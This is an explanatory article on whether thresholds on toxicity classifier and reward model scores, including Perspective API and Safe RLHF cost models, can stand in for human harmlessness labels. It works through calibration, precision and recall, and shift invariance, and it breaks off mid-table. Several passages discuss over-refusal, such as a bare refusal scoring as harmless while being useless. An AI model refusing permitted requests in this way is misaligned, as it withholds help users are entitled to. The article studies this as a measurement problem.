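# Can one safety threshold on reward and toxicity scores replace human judgements of harmlessness?

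## What are the scores, and where are thresholds put on them?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write far more text than people could check. Developers therefore use a second program to give each text a numerical score, and they pick a threshold, the score that separates texts counted as safe from those counted as unsafe. Many then call a text harmless based on its score alone. Whether a score can replace a human judgement in this way depends first on which score it is.

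A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, usually from 0 to 1, of how likely people are to see a text as rude, abusive or hateful. Developers train the classifier to predict the labels people gave to a large set of comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the page for the widely used Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation.

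A reward score comes from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two answers to the same request to give the chosen answer the higher score. A cost model learns to score harm in the same way, with extra labels that set which side of zero counts as harmful.

All of these scores have to be checked against human safety labels. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers check question-answer pairs against 14 kinds of harm, from self-harm to financial crime. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Other projects gave much looser instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked workers to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour and mark the more harmful of two replies, but let them decide what "harmful" meant. *Beyond the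 Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of that data, found that some of the supposed provocations could hardly lead to harm, such as a question about whether time only flows forward.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot: "My bathroom tiles are filthy. Can I mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner?" Here are four invented replies.

| Reply | Likely result of a toxicity threshold | Harmless? | Helpful? |
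|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh shit, no, that makes a really fucking nasty gas. Use one or the other and open a window." | flagged | yes | yes |
| "Certainly! Combining the two is a lovely way to get a deeper clean." | passed | no | no |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | passed | yes | no |
| "No. Together they give off a poisonous gas. Use one of them alone and open a window." | passed | yes | yes |

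The threshold gets the first two wrong. The first and last replies give the same advice and differ only in the swearing. Discourse, which makes forum software, warns administrators that friendly curse words easily exceed the threshold on the standard Perspective model. Surge AI, which sells human labelling, collected 500 posts with friendly profanity and 500 with hostile profanity. Perspective scored 87% of the hostile posts and 61% of the friendly ones above 0.9. This was a vendor's own test on posts chosen to be difficult, so the 61% does not estimate the error rate on ordinary text.

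The second reply contains no rude words and is dangerous only as an answer to the question above it. Without that question, a reader can't tell what "the two" are. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) tested Perspective and an open classifier called Detoxify on replies that are unsafe only in context, and found that both performed close to random guessing. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about more serious cases, noting that an answer can be polite and free of profanity and still give detailed instructions for a crime.

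Whether a reward score does better depends on what people were comparing when they trained the reward model. Ji and colleagues give the example of a question about making methamphetamine, where a thorough recipe is helpful but also extremely harmful. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. But the two qualities don't always conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), the reward model trained for harmlessness beat the one trained for helpfulness on tests that penalise answers that look helpful but mislead.

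Researchers disagree about how to score a bare refusal. *Constitutional AI* (2022) points out that an assistant that answered everything with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless, and crowdworkers on the same group's earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The rating guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) gives an unexplained refusal 0 on a harmlessness scale from −3 to 3. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that a harmful request followed by a refusal can count as safe under the BeaverTails labels, while many moderation datasets treat the request itself as harmful. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) avoids this problem by using categories instead of a single scale. Its model judge, a general language model prompted to rate answers, labels each one as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

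### A hundred texts

Measuring how well a threshold works requires comparing its results with human labels. In a hypothetical set of 100 texts, people judge 20 unsafe.

| | People judge unsafe | People judge safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold flags | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Threshold passes | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of all texts that people judge unsafe, here 20%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that people judge unsafe, here 12 of 16 (75%). Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the threshold flags, here 12 of 20 (60%). The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that the threshold flags, here 4 of 80 (5%).

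Authors do confuse these two quantities. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) had people check 200 conversations that a language model had labelled toxic and a second automatic check had not overturned. Seven were not toxic, and the paper calls this a false-positive rate of 3.5%, but it is one minus precision in the terms above. The mistake matters because the two quantities can differ widely, as they do in the table, where they are 5% and 25%.

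Raw agreement between the threshold and people is 88%, but a threshold that flagged nothing would still agree with people on 80 of the 100. Cohen's kappa is an agreement statistic that corrects for this. The first step is to calculate how often two raters would agree by chance, given how often each one labels an item unsafe, which here is 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.704. Kappa is then the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. Full agreement gives 1, and the threshold that flags nothing gets 0.

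The table can't show calibration because its scores have already been turned into yes or no. A score is calibrated if, among texts given 0.7, about 70% are unsafe. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, makes a related claim about Perspective, that a score of 0.7 means seven in ten moderators would call the text toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic, and that no real stream of text has that balance.

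### Four places for a threshold

Developers can put a threshold on a model's training text and drop whatever scores too high. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers on Perspective and counted 29 that used it this way. The model never learns from a document dropped by mistake, and the mistake goes unnoticed because nobody is there to complain. A toxic document kept by mistake is one among very many, and later training may offset it. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) scored a tenth of their training text and found that about 0.2% of the English documents scored 0.5 or above. They kept the toxic text, partly so that the model could help detect hate speech and partly because filtering might erase some groups of people from the data.

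Thresholds also shape the reward during training. In Llama 2, the reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On a test set, the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45% of the unsafe answers. Where the prompt had no tag, training rewarded such answers for being helpful. *SafeLLM* (2025) gives a reward of −1 if the combined toxicity score is above the threshold and +1 otherwise. A mistake in the reward affects more than one answer because the model learns from it.

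Live models and forums can use a threshold to block or flag text immediately. Discourse lets administrators flag every new post or chat message whose toxicity score crosses a value they set. With chatbots, a miss can give a user harmful advice about bleach, and a false alarm can withhold a warning because it contains a swear word. Which error is worse depends on whom it affects. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) suggests that developers looking for abusive users may want to put precision ahead of recall to avoid false accusations. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds that wrongly flagging a comment harms its human author, whose freedom of speech deserves protection, but that this concern does not apply to a language model's output.

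The last place thresholds appear is in evaluation reports, where they turn scores into a rate of harmless or harmful outputs. The papers apply them to very different scores. *HRLAIF* (2024) measures harmlessness by the share of answers that a toxicity classifier flags. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a "toxic ratio", the share of outputs that Perspective scores above 50%. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) has a model judge rate harm from 0 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as harmful.

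*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) scores answers with a reward model. An answer counts as harmless if it scores −3 or higher and as helpful if it scores above −2. Pant chose both thresholds by looking through samples and did not check the resulting rates against human ratings. Pant also reports that the untrained model often produced empty or irrelevant answers, which tended to get very low scores. An empty answer can therefore count as harmful even though it can't hurt anyone. Evaluation errors affect users indirectly, when a developer releases the wrong model or a reader believes a safety claim that nobody tested with people.

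### Three ways to stand in for people

A developer may want a threshold to replace human judgement in judging which of several models is safest, what share of one model's answers is unsafe, or whether a particular answer is unsafe. A threshold that is good enough for one of these tasks can be useless for another.

A threshold needs the least accuracy when it is used only to rank models. It can misjudge many texts and still rank the models correctly, provided its errors affect them all equally. Often they don't. A toxicity threshold will rank a model that swears but gives sound advice below one that is polite but dangerous. Detecting such mistakes requires a human ranking of the same models. Touvron and colleagues did roughly this when they used reward scores to choose among candidate versions and had people rate the major ones. Their caution was justified, since their own reward model favoured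 Llama 2-Chat over ChatGPT by more than GPT-4 did when it was the judge.

Pant's figures show how easily a ranking can change even when the scorer stays the same. He compared an untrained model with three trained versions on 50 prompts containing the word "kill", "murder" or "rape". SFT means training on the answers people preferred, and DPO means training directly on their comparisons between answers.

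| Model | Share at −3 or higher | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48% | −3.52 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | −3.68 |
| Untrained | 42% | −3.60 |
| DPO | 36% | −3.58 |

The models ranked second and last by the threshold swap places when ranked by the average. Each model has 50 answers, and first and last place by the threshold are only six answers apart.

For a rate, false alarms and misses have to cancel out, or someone has to know how far they fail to. The arithmetic is short. The number of flagged texts is the number of hits divided by precision, and the number of unsafe texts is the number of hits divided by recall. Hence

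$$\frac{\text{share flagged}}{\text{share unsafe}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

In the table of 100 texts, recall divided by precision is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8, so the threshold flags 16% of the texts, while people judge 20% toxic. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) compared Perspective with the majority vote of three of its authors on chatbot replies and found a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64. On texts like those, the flagged share would overstate the toxic share by about a fifth. The authors considered Perspective accurate enough for their evaluation, which may be fair, but nearly half of the replies it flagged were not toxic by their vote.

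Judging a single text is the hardest case, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a classifier on 4,000 online comments with human labels. The classifier flagged 314 comments as toxic and people had labelled 316 toxic, so its estimate of the rate was almost perfect. But only 196 comments were in both groups. A website that deleted the flagged comments would remove 118 that people considered fine and leave up 120 that they considered toxic.

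## What does a toxicity score measure?

The standard source of toxicity scores for most of the past decade has been the Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. It takes a piece of text and returns a toxicity score, plus separate scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. The meaning of the toxicity score depends on what Jigsaw asked people about the training comments and how it turned their answers into a scale.

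### From a comment to a number

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews, documentation and published code to work out how Jigsaw built its toxicity models. Jigsaw showed comments, some from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, to paid crowdworkers. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw merged the ratings into one label per comment and trained neural networks to predict the labels from the words.

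Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave. Under the workers' instructions, a comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this turns an "and" into an "or". A worker could mark "Holy shit, you're right" as toxic because it is rude, although it is unlikely to make anyone leave. This may partly explain why Perspective gives friendly swearing such high scores.

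The public definition also has a weakness, because toxic text doesn't always make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same insult can repel one reader and hold another's attention, so whether a text is "likely to make someone leave" depends on the reader as well as the text.

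Perspective also scores text without knowing who is speaking, to whom, or in reply to what. This is a particular problem for text that quotes hateful language in order to condemn it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes an audit by university researchers in which Perspective classified fewer than one in five such texts correctly. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the system also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from the published documentation. A chatbot's answer can be several times that long, and abuse in its last paragraph would have had no effect on the score.

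Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research group behind the service, once described the score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic. This description is more modest than the public definition and a better guide to what the score measures.

A language model can get the best possible toxicity score by writing nothing. *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used test, gives a model the first half of a sentence and measures the toxicity of what it writes next. *GLaM* (2021) gave empty continuations a toxicity of 0 because Perspective could not process them, and noted that they could represent a chatbot refusing to respond. An empty answer could still count as harmful under Pant's threshold on reward scores, so the two measures can disagree about the same response.

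### Confidence and severity

A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to call a text toxic, so a higher score doesn't mean that the text is worse. Rieder and Skop quote Jigsaw's documentation, which describes each score as the likelihood that a reader will perceive an attribute, such as toxicity, in the comment.

A toxicity score estimates the share of readers who would call a message toxic, which can differ from how serious the message is. Nearly everyone would call "You're a fucking idiot" toxic, so its score should be close to 1. "I know which school your daughter goes to" could come from a stalker or from another parent. If half of readers found it toxic, its score should be 0.5, even though it could be far more serious than the insult. A threshold of 0.7 would flag the insult and pass the possible threat, even if both scores were perfectly accurate.

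Jigsaw offers a separate score for severe toxicity, trained on the same ratings to detect "very toxic" comments. This score is also a probability, so 0.9 means that the text is very likely to be "very toxic". It doesn't measure how harmful the text is compared with others in that group.

### Is 0.7 a probability?

Authors disagree about whether a toxicity score can be read as a probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) says it can because Jigsaw calibrated the model with isotonic regression. This method takes texts with raw scores and human labels, and fits a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises. The height of each step is the share of texts in that range of raw scores that people labelled toxic. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which presents a tool for provoking toxic output from language models, relies on the earlier paper for the same reading. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara,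 Pierri and colleagues, 2024) and Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading and say the score has no meaning in absolute terms.

Specifying which texts the scores were calibrated for resolves much of the disagreement. Isotonic regression makes scores match the labels on the set used for fitting. Half of Jigsaw's set was toxic, so a score of 0.7 could be an accurate probability there but far too high on a stream where toxic texts are rare. The size of the gap depends on how common toxic texts are in the stream.

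Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective scores with human judgements of tweets sent to candidates before Britain's 2017 general election. They gave five trained annotators Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity and 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of scores. At a score of about 0.7, the probability that a majority called the tweet toxic was only about 0.2.

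This result is bad for both common readings of the score. If 0.7 is the probability that a text is toxic, the figure should have been about 0.7. If it means that seven in ten people would object, as *aiXamine* has it, a majority of five annotators should have objected even more often. Assuming that the five judge independently and each has a 0.7 chance of objecting, the probability that at least three do is

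$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

Vidgen and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Perspective's raw scores had a Brier score of 0.25 on held-out tweets, the same as predicting 0.5 for every tweet. Recalibrating the scores on the other annotated tweets reduced it to 0.06.

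The study covers only tweets, labelled by five annotators who were all under 31 and university educated. One annotator found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another found 103. But the fitted curve for each of the five lay well below Perspective's scores, so the choice of annotator doesn't explain the gap.

The scores were much better at ranking tweets by toxicity. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It was 0.899 on this sample, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Recalibration barely changes the ranking, so a classifier can rank texts well even when its scores are badly wrong as probabilities.

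Anyone who turns the score into a yes or no therefore needs a reason for the threshold they choose. *RealToxicityPrompts* uses 0.5. Vidgen and colleagues give 0.8 as Perspective's recommendation, while a 2023 study of chatbot requests took 0.7 from Perspective's website. The choice can change a result considerably. Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the British election, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7, and the pattern over time also differed between the two thresholds.

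### Comments, politics and language models

Jigsaw built Perspective for comment sections, but researchers have used it well beyond them. Hartmann and colleagues counted 50 papers that used it to study online discussion and 61 that used it to evaluate language models, in addition to the 29 that filtered training data with it. Perspective's errors carry directly into the findings of these 140 papers. The other papers they collected were 83 that tested it as a baseline against other classifiers and 18 critiques.

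Researchers often wanted to measure something other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found studies of hate speech, political incivility and language-model safety that used the toxicity score without mentioning that it measures something else. One of their examples shows how badly this can go. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human coding of political incivility. They tried every threshold and looked at F1, which combines precision and recall:

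$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect classifier gets 1, and Perspective's best result was 0.33. Precision and recall of one third each would give that result. Two of every three flagged tweets would then be civil, and two of every three uncivil tweets would go unflagged.

The low F1 may be partly because incivility was uncommon. One available threshold flags every tweet, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. If that threshold gave an F1 of no more than 0.33, then at most about a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, and a high F1 is harder to reach for rare categories. Still, a better threshold could not have solved the problem, since the researchers had tried them all. A politician can attack an opponent's honesty in language that any comment section would allow.

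Motte uses the toxicity score as the main measure of offensive language in every tweet that members of Congress posted between June 2017 and December 2022. Motte also has a language model code each tweet under a definition written for politics, which excludes respectful criticism. With this second measure, researchers can check whether a finding holds under a different definition.

Hartmann and colleagues' most serious criticism is that the evaluation is circular. Google and DeepMind have both reported using Perspective to filter training text, and researchers then use Perspective to measure the toxicity of language models. Suppose the classifier overrates the toxicity of friendly swearing and underrates that of polite threats. The filter would remove the swearing and leave the threats. A model trained on the remaining text would swear less and get an excellent toxicity score, but it might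 still threaten people politely. The evaluation can't reveal the filter's mistakes because both rely on the same classifier.

Researchers also trained new classifiers on data labelled by Perspective, then tested them against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled. High agreement in such a test shows that the new classifier has learned to copy Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues give examples of this circularity but do not measure how large its effect is. Their reasoning is sound, though, and the remedy is simple in principle, since people could rate the finished model instead.

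### A scale that moved

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users, so the same text could get different scores in different years. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this mattered by rescoring old texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues first rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, each split into a prompt and a continuation. A prompt counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5. They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49% after rescoring, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from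 about 25,000 to 5,228.

A new version of a toxicity scorer may well be better than the old one, and the fall in scores doesn't show which was closer to human judgement. The problem is comparing scores from different versions. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models on many tests, added models over time and kept the toxicity scores they had received on arrival. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from all 37 models. The share of outputs that counted as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and it moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

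The least toxic models hardly changed rank, so HELM's readers could still have identified them. But in the crowded lower part of the table, a model's rank depended partly on when it was tested.

The same problem can make a new method look better than it is. Researchers trying to make models less toxic often copy the results of earlier methods from earlier papers and score only their own method, which gives it an advantage if Perspective has become more lenient in the meantime. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a method called UDDIA only months after its publication. Its expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the change. When they rescored all the methods with the same version of Perspective, UDDIA compared less well with the other methods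 than in its original paper.

They advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore older outputs before comparing anything with them. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest running a fixed set of control texts through the classifier whenever a new model is added. If their scores have changed, all the earlier models need rescoring.

### Chats with assistants

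People talk to chatbots differently from how they talk to each other in comment sections. They mostly ask questions and give instructions, and a request for something vile can be polite. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,166 requests that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. Human annotators labelled about 7% of them toxic, including "jailbreaks", which try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules and often look harmless.

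The researchers then tested several classifiers on the human-labelled part of the test data, using the recommended threshold for each. The last row gives results for a small language model they trained on their own data.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Model trained on Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
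| Model trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Perspective was nearly always right when it flagged a request as toxic, but it missed 97% of the toxic requests. Recall divided by precision is about 0.03, so a developer who estimated the share of toxic requests from the share flagged would have reported about one thirty-fourth of the true figure.

The last two rows suggest that the training text accounts for much of the difference. Both show the same type of model, but the one trained on chatbot requests found more than three times as many toxic requests as the one trained on Jigsaw's comments. It had the advantage of learning from the same annotators who made the test, but the gap is so wide that a threshold chosen for comments can't be used for chatbot requests without a new check.

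These were users' requests, but a developer may care more about the model's replies. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) compared Perspective's scores for model output with those of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model (a classifier that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy). One output advised readers on buying marijuana seeds. Llama Guard scored it 0.93 and Perspective 0.08. Another continued a pornographic prompt with an invitation to click on a link. Llama Guard scored it 0.97 and Perspective 0.02. The researchers chose the cases where the two classifiers differed most, so these examples don't show how often such disagreements occur. The scores can disagree without either program malfunctioning, since the seed advice breaks a rule about drugs but contains no rude words.

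Even so, researchers still use Perspective to test chatbots. *aiXamine*, published in 2025, sends models the toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which were selected using Perspective scores, and then uses Perspective to score the replies.

### The score as a first pass

Although Perspective did badly in their test, Lin and colleagues also found it useful for labelling thousands of requests, most of which were harmless. In a trial on 720 requests, no Perspective threshold separated toxic from non-toxic requests well, but higher scores generally went with a higher chance of toxicity. So they set a very low threshold, 10<sup>−1.43</sup> (about 0.04), and treated every request below it as non-toxic. In the trial, this missed one of 48 toxic requests.

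In the first stage of the actual work, 4,668 of 7,599 requests fell below the threshold, so people had to label only the other 2,931, which saved about 60% of the labour. The estimate of how many toxic requests the threshold missed is rough, because with only 48 toxic examples, a true miss rate of one in ten would be compatible with the result. Missing some toxic requests may be acceptable when building a dataset.

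The same classifier, on the same kind of text, had a recall of about 98% at a threshold of 0.04 and 2.7% at 0.7. These figures come from different samples, but sampling differences could not explain a gap that large. At 0.7 the score was used to identify toxic requests, whereas at 0.04 it was used only to identify requests that people could skip, which requires a reasonable ranking but not calibrated scores.

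Websites also use the score as a first pass, with a high threshold and a person making the final decision. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to its commenting software, gives a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose draft scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software holds it for a moderator to review. A false alarm wastes some of the commenter's time and irritates them. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw also discourages fully automated moderation, because machine learning models will always make some mistakes.

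Any first pass can miss harmful text among the texts that nobody reads. On a Coral site, a comment that scores 0.75 is published without review. Lin and colleagues' far lower threshold would still have passed the pornographic link that Perspective scored at 0.02. Checking a random sample of the texts below the threshold would show how much harmful text gets through, and would take little time compared with reading everything.

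### After 31 December 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. It cites reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to apply a definition such as "harmless means below 0.5 on Perspective" to a new model, or check an old result by scoring the outputs again. A developer also can't keep the 0.5 threshold and switch to another classifier. That classifier learned from different labels and its makers scaled it differently, so the same threshold may flag ten times as many texts, or a tenth as many.

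Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. A developer can run a new classifier on the same texts and find the threshold at which it flags about as many as Perspective did. Using this threshold would help to continue a series of measurements, but it would also carry forward Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison, and using human labels for new evaluations wherever possible.

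The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its faults. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and has the same trouble with friendly swearing. But users can download and keep its weights, so its scale need not change. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. On Discourse's support forum, users and staff are already discussing a switch to general language models. Administrators who switch will have to choose their thresholds again, and they will need some human-labelled posts to do it.

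## Does a reward score have a fixed zero point?

A toxicity classifier learns from labels on single comments, so its scores have a definite meaning, at least for the texts it was trained on. Most reward models learn only from comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers without saying whether either is good enough. Applying a threshold to a reward score therefore treats it as an absolute judgement, although the annotators made only relative ones.

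### What comparisons leave open

Developers usually train a reward model with a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the reward score of answer A to prompt x. The formula gives the probability that people prefer A to B as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2.5 gives about 92%. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer people chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

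$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Now add a number $c(x)$ to every score. It can differ from prompt to prompt, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. It cancels out of every comparison:

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The loss stays the same, so more comparisons of this kind can't show which value of $c(x)$ is right. For the question about bleach and ammonia, the correct warning might score −1 and the cheerful go-ahead −3.5.

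| Scores | Correct warning | Dangerous answer | Loss | Threshold at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −3.5 | 0.079 | passes only the warning |
| Both lowered by 3 | −4 | −6.5 | 0.079 | blocks both |
| Both raised by 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.079 | passes both |

If the scores for every prompt shifted by the same amount, a developer could move the threshold by that amount. A shift that varies between prompts is harder to correct. Suppose the scores for the bleach question are 3 points lower, while a safe and an unsafe answer about sleeping pills stay at −1 and −3.5. The correct warning about bleach now scores −4, below the unsafe answer about pills, so no single threshold can pass the warning and block the unsafe answer.

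Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer doesn't give the score a fixed zero point. Llama 2's developers did this and required a larger gap between the two scores when the preference was stronger. But their loss still depended only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

Their data also shows that a comparison reveals little about whether an answer is safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of their safety comparisons, and both were unsafe in 35%. The comparison loss raises the better answer's score in the same way whether that answer is safe or unsafe.

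With DPO, the training method in two of Pant's models, the shift appears in the formula itself. A model trained this way can also serve as a reward model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give its reward as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the answer under the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt. It cancels when someone compares two answers to the same prompt, so the usual calculation leaves it out. A threshold on the remaining score is therefore off by an unknown amount that varies by prompt.

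### How much do scores shift in practice?

The loss permits an arbitrary shift in scores for each prompt, but a trained model's scores may be more consistent than that. The same network scores every prompt, so it can't easily learn a separate shift for each one. Similar answers, such as standard refusals, also appear under many prompts, which may help keep the scores on a common scale.

Llama 2's developers tested their reward scores on single answers. They collected prompts for helpfulness and safety and had three annotators rate the answers on a seven-point scale. Overall, the reward scores were well calibrated with the ratings. The developers concluded that the scores were useful for measuring single answers, even though they had trained the reward models on pairs of answers.

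This is a serious reply to the shift argument because it suggests the shifts were small enough for an overall pattern to remain. It applies to their own reward models, tested on the kind of answers those models were trained to score. A good overall fit can also hide large errors on particular prompts, and their safety threshold of 0.15 still missed 45% of unsafe answers. They also worried that the scores might drift away from human preferences once they trained a model to maximise those scores.

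A developer who only wants to rank models can avoid the problem by giving all of them the same prompts and comparing their average scores. Each prompt's shift then affects every model equally and cancels out. In all three rows of the table, a model that gives the correct warning beats one that gives the dangerous answer by 2.5 points. The shifts don't cancel out if the developer instead counts how many answers pass the threshold, and the safer model wins that count in the first row but ties in the other two.

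### Labels that set zero

To set a zero point, developers can collect labels for single answers as well as comparisons. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for their cost model. Crowdworkers labelled each answer harmful or harmless, using the 14 categories from BeaverTails, and also chose the more harmful answer in each pair. The cost model's loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

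Here $C$ is the cost, $y_w$ is now the more harmful answer, and each $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the familiar comparison. The other two are small only if harmful answers have costs above zero and harmless answers have costs below it. Dai and colleagues describe each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and always has a cost of zero.

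Adding the same number to every cost now changes the loss. If a harmless answer has a cost of −1 and a harmful one has a cost of 1.5, the loss is about 0.59. Adding 3 to both doesn't change the comparison term, but it makes the harmless answer's cost positive when it should be negative, and the loss rises to about 2.22.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), a later paper, defines an answer as safe if and only if its cost is zero or less. The evidence doesn't support a definition that strict, because a cost model only predicts the human labels. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all their rounds put about 86% of test answers on the correct side of zero. They used human labels to measure how often their finished chatbot gave harmful answers, and the rate was 2.45% on their evaluation prompts. A cost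 model that misclassifies about one answer in seven would be poor at measuring a rate that low.

The chatbot's training also used zero differently. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but this was hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 5 have an average of −1.3, so a model could meet a limit on the average while one answer in ten was clearly harmful.

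In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the labels don't reliably keep safe answers below zero. When annotators compare two safe answers, the comparison still pushes the slightly worse one towards a higher cost. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so in their view the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer above zero.

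They are right about which way the comparisons push the scores, but less convincing about how the number of comparisons compares with the number of labels. In Dai and colleagues' loss, each comparison includes the labels of both answers, so ten comparisons bring twenty label terms. The comparisons and labels also don't have to conflict. Five safe answers could have costs of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, which are in the right order and all below zero. A safe answer ends up above zero only if something else interferes, such as a limit on how far apart the scores can be, inconsistent annotations or a lower weight on the labels.

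Their test results are harder to dismiss. They scored 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot with both its cost model and a rival model of their own. Human experts then reviewed the answers.

| Cost model | Answers it passed as safe | Of these, safe according to experts |
|---|---|---|
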